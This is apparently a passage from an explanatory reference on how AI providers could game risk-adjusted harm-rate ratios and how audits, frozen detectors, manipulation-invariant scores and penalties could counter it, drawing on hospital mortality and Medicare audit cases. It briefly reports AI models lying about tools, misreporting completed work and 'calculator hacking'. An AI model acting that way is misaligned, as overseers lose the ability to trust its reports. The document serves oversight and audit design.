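The cleanest test would be to calculate one ratio twice, with and without the palliative-care code, and count the trusts that change performance band. Telstra Health UK's accounts don't include that count. The company reports that nearly a third of trusts changed band for 2022–23 under HSMR+, but it had also changed the diagnosis groups and the measures of deprivation and other illnesses, and added a frailty index.

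The gap between measures can be large for a single trust. Oxford University Hospitals' *Learning from deaths report* (2024) gives the trust a SHMI of 0.86 for the year to March 2024, or 14% fewer deaths than expected, and an HSMR of 93.8 for the year to June, or 6% fewer. Both put it in the "lower than expected" band. Without the trust's two hospices, the HSMR was 82. *Assessing the quality of hospitals* reports an older case, in which Basildon and Thurrock Hospital's ratio for 2007–08 was 132 by one company's method and 107 by another's. The article is a critique of such ratios, so its example is probably more extreme than most.

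Most trusts' HSMRs seem to change much less. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites an earlier study in which leaving out patients' other illnesses changed the HSMR by more than 5 points at only 16% of trusts. A coarse adjustment therefore makes a large difference at only a minority of hospitals, presumably those with unusual patients.

The SHMI, England's coarser measure, has not ended arguments about coding. *Trusts blame high SHMIs on poor coding*, a report in the health managers' magazine HSJ, found that more than half of the trusts that did badly on the new indicator blamed coding, particularly of palliative care. Trusts can also change their SHMI without changing any risk factor. Some now record same-day emergency patients in a separate dataset that the indicator doesn't use, and NHS England warns in *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026)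 that this may raise their ratios.

In 2025, 101 of 118 trusts were within the expected range on the SHMI, 9 were above it and 8 were below. Seven of the eight trusts below the range had also been below it the year before. Either lasting differences in care or lasting differences in patients that the indicator does not adjust for would produce that pattern. NHS England describes a high ratio as a "smoke alarm" that calls for investigation and says the indicator does not measure quality of care.

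### Give less weight to factors the provider can influence

A designer can also keep a risk factor that the provider influences but limit its effect on the score. The SHMI groups patients' other illnesses into categories, and once a patient is in the top category, further codes add nothing to the score.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how much weight such data deserve. They are economists, and their examples include borrowers who open or close accounts to improve a credit score and websites that rewrite pages to rank higher in searches. In their model the decision-maker sees a recorded value that mixes truth and gaming:

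recorded value = true value + m × weight × gaming ability

Here m measures how easy or worthwhile the data are to manipulate. People game more when the decision-maker gives the data more weight, and some are better at it than others. The decision-maker wants the decision to be as close as possible to the true value.

In their numerical example, m is 1, and true values and gaming ability are independent and vary equally. The errors below follow from their formula if the decision-maker also subtracts the average inflation.

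| Approach | Weight on the data | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trust the data as if nobody gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimate until the weight fits the gamed data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Trusting the data completely is as bad as ignoring them. The best weight is also lower than the one that repeated re-estimation would settle on. A weight of 0.68 already makes the best use of the data as they stand, so lowering it slightly loses almost nothing at first, and it reduces gaming, which makes the data more accurate. Re-estimating from the cleaner data would then give a weight of 0.74, but the decision-maker has to keep the lower weight, because raising it would bring the gaming back.

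Committing to a lower weight gains little in this example. Most of the improvement comes from simply taking gaming into account. The gain from committing can be much larger when the people with the highest true values are the least able to game.

The theory suggests two consequences for harm rates, though both are inferences. First, unless the riskiest providers are also the worst at gaming, the best weight on a measure falls as the stakes rise. An adversarial label that works well on an internal dashboard may therefore deserve less weight in a ratio used to decide whether a model can be released. Second, AI providers would need a common rule. Frankel and Kartik point out that a single bank can't keep the weight on its data low while its competitors use the data fully, which is an argument for government intervention.

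Frankel and Kartik call their model deliberately stylised. It assumes that gaming produces nothing of value, and the result can reverse if the decision-maker cares enough about the ability behind the gaming. Getting better at detecting attackers is useful, and a lower weight on the label also reduces a provider's reward for doing so.

Nobody has measured how readily AI providers would change their labels if a ratio depended on them, so any weight would be a judgement. Such estimates are possible in other fields. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight studied decision rules that account for manipulation, such as those that decide which households get aid, and tested their approach in a field experiment. They quote anecdotes of people hiding assets, or borrowing and lending children.

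### Freeze the risk model and the harm definitions

Freezing the reference model, as in the earlier tests, can also be a reporting rule. The provider fixes its detectors, thresholds, reference rates and harm definitions before the period begins and uses them until it ends. Any changes take effect in the next period, when the provider publishes the previous period's figure calculated with both the old and new methods. This prevents the provider from refitting the model on a bad quarter or redefining a harm partway through.

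Freezing the detector raises the provider's O/E ratio when users change faster than the model, because harms from a new jailbreak that the detector misses add to observed harms (O) but add almost nothing to expected harms (E). A three-month freeze would distort the ratio less than a year-long one, but it would let the provider change its definitions four times a year. The designer could allow urgent additions between updates if the provider reports them separately and leaves them out of the main ratio.

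A report should compare harm rates with both a fixed reference and one that is updated each period. The publisher of the hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) re-based it every year on national results, and the Health Service Journal noted that a trust could improve without its score improving, because other trusts had improved more. An updated reference helps customers compare providers today, but regulators need a fixed one to see whether chatbots are becoming safer.

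### Subtract a fixed percentage

Medicare reduces private plans' risk scores by 5.9%, the smallest cut the law allows, to offset expected inflation of the scores. With a uniform cut like this, an auditor of AI harm rates wouldn't need logs, relabelling or an estimate for each company, and nobody could dispute an individual company's adjustment.

In Frankel and Kartik's model, if everyone had the same gaming ability, the inflation would be the same for all and the decision-maker could subtract it exactly. When providers differ, the deduction is too small for some and too large for others. Suppose a regulator takes 10% off every provider's expected harms. If the invented chatbot's provider has relabelled its 19,300 conversations, E falls from 1,098 to 988 and the ratio is 1.11, still below the true 1.20. If the provider labelled honestly, E falls from 915 to 824 and the ratio is 1.33. An honest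 provider would have to inflate its scores by 11% to restore its original ratio, so the deduction may encourage gaming.

A fixed deduction is best kept for reports that nobody can check in detail. If an auditor has re-scored a provider's traffic with a frozen model, the designer can instead subtract the amount that provider actually added to its risk scores.

### Publish several versions of the figure

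A provider could publish the raw rate and the adjusted ratio side by side with the ratio under a stricter adversarial label, one that requires, for example, last year's and this year's detectors to agree. After the relabelling, the invented chatbot's raw rate would still be 37% above the reference system's, its adjusted ratio would be 1.00, and its ratio under the stricter label would be about 1.20. A reader could see that the good result depends on the new label. If the 19,300 extra attacks were real and obvious, both detectors would flag most of them, and the stricter ratio would stay near 1.00.

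The drawback is that a provider can advertise whichever figure is lowest. The rules should name the headline figure before the period begins.

A simpler ratio can also support the first. The HSMR for England as a whole fell from 115 in 2002 to 67 in 2011, or almost 6% a year. A ratio adjusted only for age, sex and diagnosis fell by 21% between 2004–05 and 2008–09, also almost 6% a year. The similar pace is weak evidence that richer coding did not drive the national fall, because the simpler ratio covered only emergency admissions and hospitals record the diagnosis too.

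NHS England publishes separate indicators for the factors that the SHMI leaves out, including the share of deaths with a palliative-care code and the depth of each trust's coding. An AI provider could do the same with the share of its traffic that is adversarial, the average number of risk factors per conversation and the number of flagged cases it closed at each severity level. These figures would not change the ratio, so the provider would gain little by distorting them.

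### Give equivalent content the same score

Burnat and Davidson found a fix, with a mathematical guarantee, for one kind of gaming. In their model, an online platform recommends posts to users, and a detector scores each post from 0 to 1 for how harmful it looks. The regulator's metric is the average score of everything the platform shows, and the platform passes if that average stays within a set limit. Many posts exist in several versions with the same meaning but different captions, thumbnails or wording, and the detector may score those versions differently.

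One harmful post in an invented catalogue scores 0.95 in its original version and 0.15 in an altered one. With a budget of 0.15, the platform can show only the altered post and still pass, although everything it shows is harmful.

Burnat and Davidson say a metric has manipulation invariance if it depends only on how much of each group of equivalent posts the platform shows, not on which versions it picks. Scoring each version directly fails this condition whenever two versions of a harmful post have different scores. The fix is to give every version the highest score in its group, so the altered post also scores 0.95. They prove that this is the smallest change that gives equivalent versions the same score without lowering any version's score.

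The guarantee takes three steps.

1. Find the highest score in each harmful group. In the catalogue these are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85.
2. Take the lowest of them, 0.85, which is called the coverage.
3. After the repair, every harmful post the platform shows scores at least 0.85, so the average over all posts is at least 0.85 times the harmful share.

Rearranging gives

true harm ≤ metric ÷ coverage

With a budget of 0.20, at most 0.20 ÷ 0.85 = 0.235 of what the platform shows can be harmful, whatever strategy it uses. Without the repair, the lowest-scoring harmful version scores 0.10, so the same calculation gives a ceiling of 2.0, or 200% of all posts, which places no limit on harmful posts.

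The simulated platform, which chose posts to maximise its own benefit, stayed well below the ceiling. Harmful posts made up 7.4% of what it showed under the repaired metric and 100% under the original. Giving each version its group's average score instead allowed 14.6%. Across 500 random catalogues, the harmful share averaged 11.6% with the repair and 100% without it. The platform's benefit fell from 0.887 to 0.684, which is a reason to expect real platforms to resist such a rule.

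All of these data are synthetic. The proof also assumes that the regulator has published a fixed list of which versions are equivalent, that the platform can't invent versions outside the list or renegotiate it, and that nobody manipulates the labels marking which posts are really harmful. The result therefore doesn't cover inflated risk scores, false adversarial labels or reclassified harms.

The guarantee also depends on a detector that catches at least one version of every harmful post. If the detector scores every version of one post at 0.05, coverage falls to 0.05 and the ceiling rises to 4. The ideal case also requires every version in a group to be equally harmful. Burnat and Davidson warn that good average agreement between human raters doesn't establish this, because a platform can concentrate on the few versions the raters got wrong.

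For a chatbot, equivalent versions would be replies that give the same dangerous instructions in plain words, inside a story or in another language. If the grader misses the story version, O falls when the model shifts towards stories, which could happen by accident if the developer trains the model against the grader. Giving all three replies the highest score that any of them receives would remove the benefit of that shift. For risk scores, each group of equivalent prompts would need the lowest score in the group, because the provider gains from a high one. Each group should include only prompts that are equally hard for the reference system.

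The ceiling would be of little use to a regulator for rare harms. If a grader gives harmless replies an average score of 0.001, which is very good, and coverage is 0.85, the ceiling can't be lower than 118 harms per 100,000 replies. That is more than ten times the invented chatbot's raw rate per conversation. The repair would still be worth making, but the guarantee is better suited to common harms.

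### What a coarser adjustment costs

The invented chatbot's report shows what a provider loses when the measure becomes harder to game, once the adversarial stratum's separate rate is removed. If the reference system's traffic is 95.4% benign, 4.2% sensitive and 0.4% adversarial, the reference rates from the first section give 8 harms per 100,000 conversations overall, as before, and 133 per 100,000 for sensitive and adversarial conversations combined.

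Merging the two strata means that relabelling the 19,300 conversations no longer lowers the provider's ratio, because both labels now carry the same score. To reach a ratio of 1.00, the provider would have to move about 188,000 benign conversations into the merged stratum, almost ten times as many. But merging also raises the chatbot's ratio under honest labelling from 1.20 to 1.29, because the chatbot handles more attacks than the reference system and no longer gets credit for them.

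The table adds a half-weight version, which sets each score midway between the separate and merged rates, and a version with a single rate for all traffic. The last column describes a different provider that is exactly as safe as the reference system but has 100,000 adversarial and 400,000 sensitive conversations.

| Treatment of the adversarial label | Chatbot's O/E | Conversations to relabel to reach 1.00 | O/E after blocking half of adversarial traffic | O/E of the safe provider with twice the attacks |
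|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rate | 1.20 | 19,300 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Half weight | 1.24 | 45,000 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Merged with sensitive | 1.29 | 188,000 | 0.95 | 1.63 |
| One rate for all traffic | 1.37 | Relabelling has no effect | 0.98 | 1.74 |

With merged strata, the safe provider appears to cause 63% more harm than the reference system, only because of who uses it. The easiest way to lower its figure would be to block those users. The original chatbot would go from 1.29 to 0.95 by blocking half of its adversarial traffic, without becoming safer in any of its remaining conversations. New York's surgeons were refusing high-risk patients even though the state adjusted for about 40 risk factors, so a coarser measure would probably make providers even more selective.

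Half weight reduces the gain from relabelling but doesn't remove it. Moving the same 19,300 conversations would lower the ratio from 1.24 to 1.13, whereas previously it fell from 1.20 to 1.00. The drawback is that the safe provider gets a ratio of 1.24.

The right measure depends on whether anyone can check the labels. If an auditor can relabel 200 conversations from the adversarial stratum, false labels on this scale are easy to find, and the separate rate is worth keeping because it treats providers with risky users fairly. If no outsider can read the logs, a merged stratum or a half weight is safer. The provider should then also publish how many users it blocked or refused and why, because blocking people in crisis improves a coarse ratio as much as blocking attackers does.

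## Who checks, with what access and what penalty

Medicare, which audits the diagnoses that private insurers record, has the longest experience with outside checks on risk scores. Most of the advice below for AI reports is inferred from that experience and from the arithmetic of the ratio.

### Keep the people who are judged away from the inputs

Checking starts inside the company. If a team's bonuses or release dates depend on the O/E ratio, other people should own the risk model, the adversarial label and the grader. Geruso and Layton found that plans owned by doctors or hospitals coded most heavily, which offers some support for this rule.

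The safety team still has to take part because it usually knows the newest attacks best. It could propose new detectors or wording, and a separate measurement group could decide whether to adopt them, run them and publish the results. That group should report to someone who gains nothing from a low ratio, such as the board's audit committee. A developer too small for two teams could deposit its detector and grader with an outside auditor before each quarter.

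Every change needs a dated log entry that records who requested it, the reason, and the previous quarter's ratio under the old and new rules. The log should include rejected proposals. An auditor can then check whether changes favour the provider too often. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower the ratio, the chance that at least 14 out of 16 would lower it is about 1 in 480. Honest changes need not split evenly, since a better detector finds more attacks, which raises E. But a team that adopted every proposal to widen the adversarial label and rejected every proposal to narrow it should have to explain why.

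According to Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage Under Continued Scrutiny*, US enforcers have accused health insurers and medical providers of "one-way" chart reviews, which look only for diagnoses to add. A chatbot provider does the equivalent if it pays people to look for attacks it missed but not for conversations it wrongly labelled as attacks.

The engineers who change a detector's threshold may be the only people who know about it. They need a way to report pressure to someone outside their management, with protection against retaliation. California's law on frontier AI models protects some employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks or breaches of the law itself. It probably wouldn't protect an engineer who reported that her manager told her to relabel ordinary conversations.

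### Why an audit has to extrapolate

In the earlier blind test, labellers rejected 56 of 200 conversations from the invented chatbot's adversarial stratum. The provider might offer to correct those 56. Each correction would lower E by 0.0095, so E would fall from 1,098 to about 1,097.5 and the ratio would stay at 1.00. The other 19,000 or so false labels would still count in the provider's favour.

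The auditor therefore has to apply the sample's result to all 69,300 conversations in the stratum. If 28% of them are false, E falls by about 184 and the ratio returns to 1.20. The provider can object that the sample may have been unlucky. To allow for this, the auditor can use a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true share exceeds with 95% confidence:

0.28 − 1.645 × √(0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.23

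Treating 23% of the stratum as false lowers E by about 151 and raises the ratio to 1.16. Because the sample is small, the provider keeps 0.04 of its undeserved improvement.

That penalty depends on the sample size. With the same share of false labels, the lower bound would bring the ratio to about 1.1 with 35 conversations and to 1.18 with 800. A provider that can limit the sample therefore has a reason to keep it small, so the auditor should choose the size.

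The result also applies only to the group the auditor sampled. An auditor who finds 28% false labels among adversarial conversations learns nothing about the labels on sensitive ones.

### Medicare's dispute over extrapolation

Medicare pays insurers before anyone checks the diagnoses they report. CMS later asks some insurers for medical records and looks for evidence of each diagnosis that raised a payment. *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage* (2023) estimates overpayments of more than $15 billion in 2019, or nearly 7% of payments to private plans. It also estimates $8 billion in underpayments.

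For most of the programme's history, CMS recovered only the overpayments it found in its audit samples. It audited 37 insurance contracts for 2007 and recouped $13.7 million. It then paused for three years to develop a method for extrapolating from samples, and by early 2023 it had recovered nothing from its own audits of later years.

The department's inspector general runs separate audits. Becker's Payer Issues' *Humana received $10.5M in Medicare Advantage overpayments, OIG audit finds* describes one that covered Humana's Louisiana business for 2017 and 2018. The auditors sampled 240 enrollee-years with high-risk diagnosis codes, and the records failed to support the code in 218 of them. The overpayments in the sample came to $553,049. From this they estimated that the plan was overpaid by at least $10.5 million, so collecting only the sampled errors would have recovered about 5% of that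 amount. The auditors chose codes that often turn out to be wrong, so the 91% failure rate does not describe the plan's diagnoses in general.

In its response to HHS OIG, the inspector general's office, Humana contested the findings and the method, objecting to the 90% confidence interval and to departures from CMS's audit procedure. The lower end of a two-sided 90% interval is the same bound as in the chatbot example. The office has continued its audits. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that two audits published in September found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years.

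CMS decided in its 2023 rule to extrapolate from its audits for payment year 2018 onwards. Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down because CMS had not given the public proper notice and a chance to comment (Crowell & Moring, *CMS Appeals Humana v. Becerra*, 2025). CMS appealed that November. At the hearing on 5 October 2026, the appeal judges seemed hesitant to accept the government's argument, according to Brewer's *5th Circ. Hints CMS Medicare Advantage Rule May Violate APA* (2026).

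Meanwhile the audits went ahead, although CMS told insurers in March 2026 that it had not decided whether to extrapolate the results for 2020. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions* (2026) gives the sample sizes as 35, 50, 100 or 200 people per contract. CMS draws each sample from the quarter of enrollees whose risk scores its models predict will fall most under audit, so it could extrapolate a result only to that group.

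In November 2026 CMS proposed the 2023 policy again, with a comment period that runs until 19 January 2027. According to Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026), CMS also wants to use smaller samples and expected to issue its first findings, for 2018 and 2019, by the end of 2026. The agency estimates that the changes would bring in about $9 billion per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026), but insurers are likely to challenge the rule.

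Part of the dispute matters directly for AI. Traditional Medicare's records, which CMS uses to set the price of each diagnosis, also contain diagnoses that the charts don't support. Insurers argue that CMS should therefore reduce its recoveries by applying a "fee-for-service adjuster". CMS refuses, saying that insurers must return money for unsupported diagnoses in any case, and that the law's requirement of equivalent payment governs only how it sets payments.

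An auditor of harm rates should adjust for labelling errors in the reference rates, whether or not the law requires the equivalent adjustment for insurers. Without this adjustment, an honest provider's ratio would rise from 1.20 to 1.27 if blind labellers wrongly rejected 10% of real attacks. The auditor can have the same labellers read a sample of the traffic behind the reference rates, and then correct only for the provider's rejections above the rate in that sample.

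### When gaming stops paying

A provider that cares only about money will game the figure unless

chance of detection × penalty > gain

Repayment alone does not meet this condition if some gaming goes undetected. The numbers in the Louisiana audit can illustrate this, although the audit does not show that Humana added the codes on purpose.

| What an insurer pays after gaining $10.5 million | Cost if caught | Chance of detection needed to deter |
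|---|---|---|
| The errors in the sample | $0.55 million | No chance is high enough |
| The extrapolated overpayment | $10.5 million | 100%, and then it only breaks even |
| Three times the overpayment | $31.5 million | More than one in three |

The False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government, allows triple damages, but only if the government proves that the insurer knew its claims were false or was reckless about whether they were true. CMS's audits don't try to prove this and, by the agency's own account, are not designed to detect fraud. The Act also lets insiders sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, which raises the chance of detection.

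No equivalent exists for AI harm rates, because no public programme bases payments to providers on them. A private contract could use the same arithmetic. Suppose a customer pays the chatbot's provider a $2 million bonus for each quarter with a ratio of 1.00 or less, and an auditor checks one randomly chosen quarter in four. An audit would almost certainly find 19,300 false labels, so the chance of detection is about 25%. If the provider only has to return the bonus, it risks an average of $0.5 million to gain $2 million. To make the false labels unprofitable on average, the total penalty, including the returned bonus, has to exceed $8 million.

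Large penalties are dangerous when auditors make mistakes. The auditor should correct every error but penalize one only when there is evidence that it was made knowingly, such as labels added after the reply or a log entry with an invented reason.

### What outsiders can check without private logs

An outside researcher can't read a provider's conversations, but could replay public ones through its model. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests how well this works.

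Two OpenAI researchers ran the company's deployment simulation on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to their release. They tested five OpenAI models for 19 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with estimates from OpenAI's private traffic.

Predictions of the private rates from the public data were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were off by less than a factor of 11. That is better than one might expect from chats two or three years old, but far too coarse for checking a harm rate. If the invented chatbot's true rate is 10.98 harms per 100,000 conversations, a threefold error in either direction would put the estimate anywhere from 3.7 to 33, while the provider's gaming changed its ratio by only 20%.

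The six categories most connected to agentic use, such as lying about tools or misreporting completed work, had errors about 37 times as large as the other categories, according to Sheahan and Carroll. WildChat consists mostly of short exchanges, so it contains few of the long, tool-using tasks where these failures arise.

Even a representative public dataset would have to be much bigger. To distinguish a rate of 10.98 per 100,000 from one of 9.15 four times out of five, a researcher needs almost five million replies from each system. Researchers also can't use public chats to check whether a provider's adversarial labels are true, because those chats don't come from the provider's own users.

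Public data are more useful for comparing models. The researchers ranked the OpenAI models within each category, once by public rate and once by private rate, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. The public chats also exposed GPT-5.1's "calculator hacking" at roughly the rate seen in production. If a developer claimed that a new model caused a tenth as much harassment as the old one, but both did equally badly on the same public chats, an outsider would have good reason to ask for the logs.

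OpenAI measured the factor of three, which only a company with private logs could do. Nobody knows whether it holds for other developers. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that AI labs check open datasets from consenting users against their own traffic, so that outsiders would at least know how wrong their estimates are likely to be.

### What access an auditor needs

Most of the tests in the earlier sections need access to private data, but few of them require a person to read many conversations.

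| Question | What the auditor needs | Does a person read users' conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the risk scores rise on the same traffic? | A frozen copy of the scorer, run on all of the quarter's traffic | No, only totals leave the provider's systems |
| Are the adversarial labels true? | Two samples of 200 from the stratum, and the time of each label | Yes |
| Did reviewers wrongly close real harms? | A sample of 200 closed cases and the grader's instructions | Yes |
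| Is the excluded traffic riskier? | Counts of how often existing filters trigger for each group of users | No |

The auditor would read about 600 of the invented chatbot's 10 million conversations. They could be read on the provider's premises, with names removed.

 

Removing names from conversations doesn't always protect people, because someone in crisis may mention a school, a hospital and a date. The most sensitive conversations are also the ones an auditor of harms most needs to see. Users who let a company improve its models with their data have not necessarily agreed to let an outside auditor read it, and business customers' contracts may forbid it. For these reasons, OpenAI keeps private conversations in-house and publishes only aggregate rates.

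Users can also delete conversations before an audit begins. To lose fewer of them, the auditor could draw the sample every week instead of at the end of the quarter. If privacy law allows, the provider could also keep each deleted conversation's label, score and date without its text. The auditor could then count the missing cases and check whether harms were unusually common among them.

### Outside evaluators in late 2026

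AI companies have begun to offer more access. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. Anthropic says they would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training and speak with staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator with that access could run every test in the table above if the company agreed to include harm rates in the work.

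Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. The concern is reasonable, because a consultancy that depends on a client for other contracts has more to lose by publishing a bad result about that client. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profit organisations that would use their own money, and it acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

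An unpaid evaluator may still not have full control over the published text. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final version. In a Financial Express opinion column, a business adviser notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants evaluators to publish key findings without editorial control and that OpenAI has called for editorial independence. The adviser proposes letting companies correct errors and identify security risks, while an independent reviewer decides what to withhold. The published version would include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement.

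That would work well for harm rates, because an audit's main result is a handful of numbers that are of no use to an attacker. A provider would have little reason to hide that labellers rejected 56 of 200 conversations, though it could have good reason to hide the exact wording of its jailbreak detector.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further and argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident and writes in a personal capacity. She argues that publication lets other scientists judge the evaluators and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. For a harm-rate audit, this would mean publishing the sampling plan, the labelling instructions and the number of rejected labels in each stratum.

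In September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to using independent external auditors. Tom's Guide notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

### What the laws reach

Laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to report incidents. A harm rate can be badly wrong even if nothing has happened that a developer must report.

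| Law or arrangement | What developers must report or allow | Reaches harm rates? | Penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; a published safety framework | No | Up to $1 million per violation, for false statements about catastrophic risk or the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents within 72 hours; a published safety framework | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
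| EU AI Act | Serious incidents; information that the European Commission requests | Only if the Commission asks | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to such requests |
| US federal guidance of October 2026 | Nothing, as it is voluntary | No | None |
| White House accord | External auditors, by promise | Only if the auditors include them | None |

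A provider that published a false harassment rate would probably break none of these rules. Harassment is not a catastrophic risk as California defines it, and the European penalty applies to what a company tells the Commission. The exception would be a developer that cited its ratio in a safety framework or sent it to the Commission when asked.

General law might reach further. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims to consumers, and it has opened an industry-wide probe into AI labs, though nothing public connects the probe to harm rates. US securities law could also apply, because it makes companies liable for material misstatements in stock-market listing filings, and Anthropic made such a filing in October 2026. A harm rate in a prospectus would carry more legal risk than the same number in a system card.

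The penalties in the state laws are small compared with the possible gains. If the chance of detection is one in four, a maximum fine of $1 million deters a company only when it would gain less than $250,000. The European maximum for a company with €10 billion in annual turnover is €300 million, which would outweigh a gain of up to €75 million at the same chance of detection.

In October, federal agencies published guidance on incidents during training and testing. According to Hoefer, it asks developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause of each incident. A separate White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and has asked a defence official to design the process. OpenAI had already pledged to disclose safety incidents within six to twelve days, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess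 AI Safety Failures* (2026). Tamper-resistant logs would also help harm-rate auditors if providers extended them from test runs to the labels on ordinary conversations.

### Which of GovAI's recommendations would reduce gaming

GovAI's September policy brief makes seven recommendations to close gaps in incident reporting. None concerns harm rates, but four would make the tests in this reference easier to run.

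If developers must report near misses as well as incidents, they can no longer remove an event from the record by moving it just below the threshold.

**Data preservation.** GovAI wants rules that specify what data developers must keep. For harm rates, this would include the original labels with their timestamps, the old grader and the frozen risk model.

The EU requires no outside investigation of the incidents that developers report, but GovAI recommends one for any sufficiently serious incident or near miss. A harm-rate rule could trigger an investigation at a numerical threshold, such as a gap of more than 5% between the reported E and the frozen model's E.

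GovAI suggests pilot schemes that reward candid, early reports. Under such a safe harbour, a provider that found its own labelling error could publish a corrected ratio without a penalty. It would still lose the benefit of the error, much as insurers must refund Medicare once they learn that a diagnosis lacks support. The protection should end once an audit has begun, because otherwise a provider could wait to see whether the auditor chose the quarter with the error before reporting it.

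Hoefer describes the problem a safe harbour would address. A frank report on what failed and what engineers knew at the time helps others prevent the next failure, but it could help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much.

### The case against heavy auditing

Reading four samples of 200 conversations, at five minutes per conversation, takes one person about 67 hours, so two independent readers need roughly 17 working days between them. Secure access, legal review and disputes over the result would probably take much longer. The Medicare audits for 2018 have taken most of a decade to approach their first findings, and CMS now gives insurers five months to submit records, as Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down On RADV Audit Changes* notes. An audit that slow would end after the chatbot had been replaced several times.

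CMS expects its whole November proposal, which covers several health programmes, to cost about $379 million over ten years and save more than $90 billion, according to National Law Review's *Proposed CMS “CRUSH” Rule*. No such comparison is possible for AI, because nobody has measured how much harm a distorted rate causes. A full audit each quarter would be a waste for a small developer whose ratio doesn't affect any decision. The rules could require every provider to deposit the frozen model and the logs, which costs little, and require a full audit only where a release, a contract or a regulator relies on the ratio.

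The case for confidentiality is stronger for inputs that would help attackers. An attacker who knew the detector's threshold could stay just below it, and attackers could use a published list of jailbreak techniques. An auditor can keep such details confidential and publish the error rates, but the public then has to rely on the auditor's judgement, which is the problem Cotra wants published evidence to solve.

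Cotra also doubts that the field is ready for verification. She argues that companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI systems are too vague to confirm or refute, and she thinks evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence instead. A risk-adjusted harm rate is a more precise claim, since it has a numerator, a denominator and a date, but the methods for checking one are just as untested, and nobody knows how often blind relabelling would lead checkers to wrongly accuse an honest provider.

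Medicare's experience suggests that a regulator should settle its audit method before money depends on it. CMS first published a plan to extrapolate audit findings in December 2010, and almost sixteen years later insurers were still contesting it in court. A regulator could ask a few AI providers to undergo penalty-free trial audits, publish how far independent auditors disagreed about the same logs, and only then decide how large a discrepancy should count against a provider.
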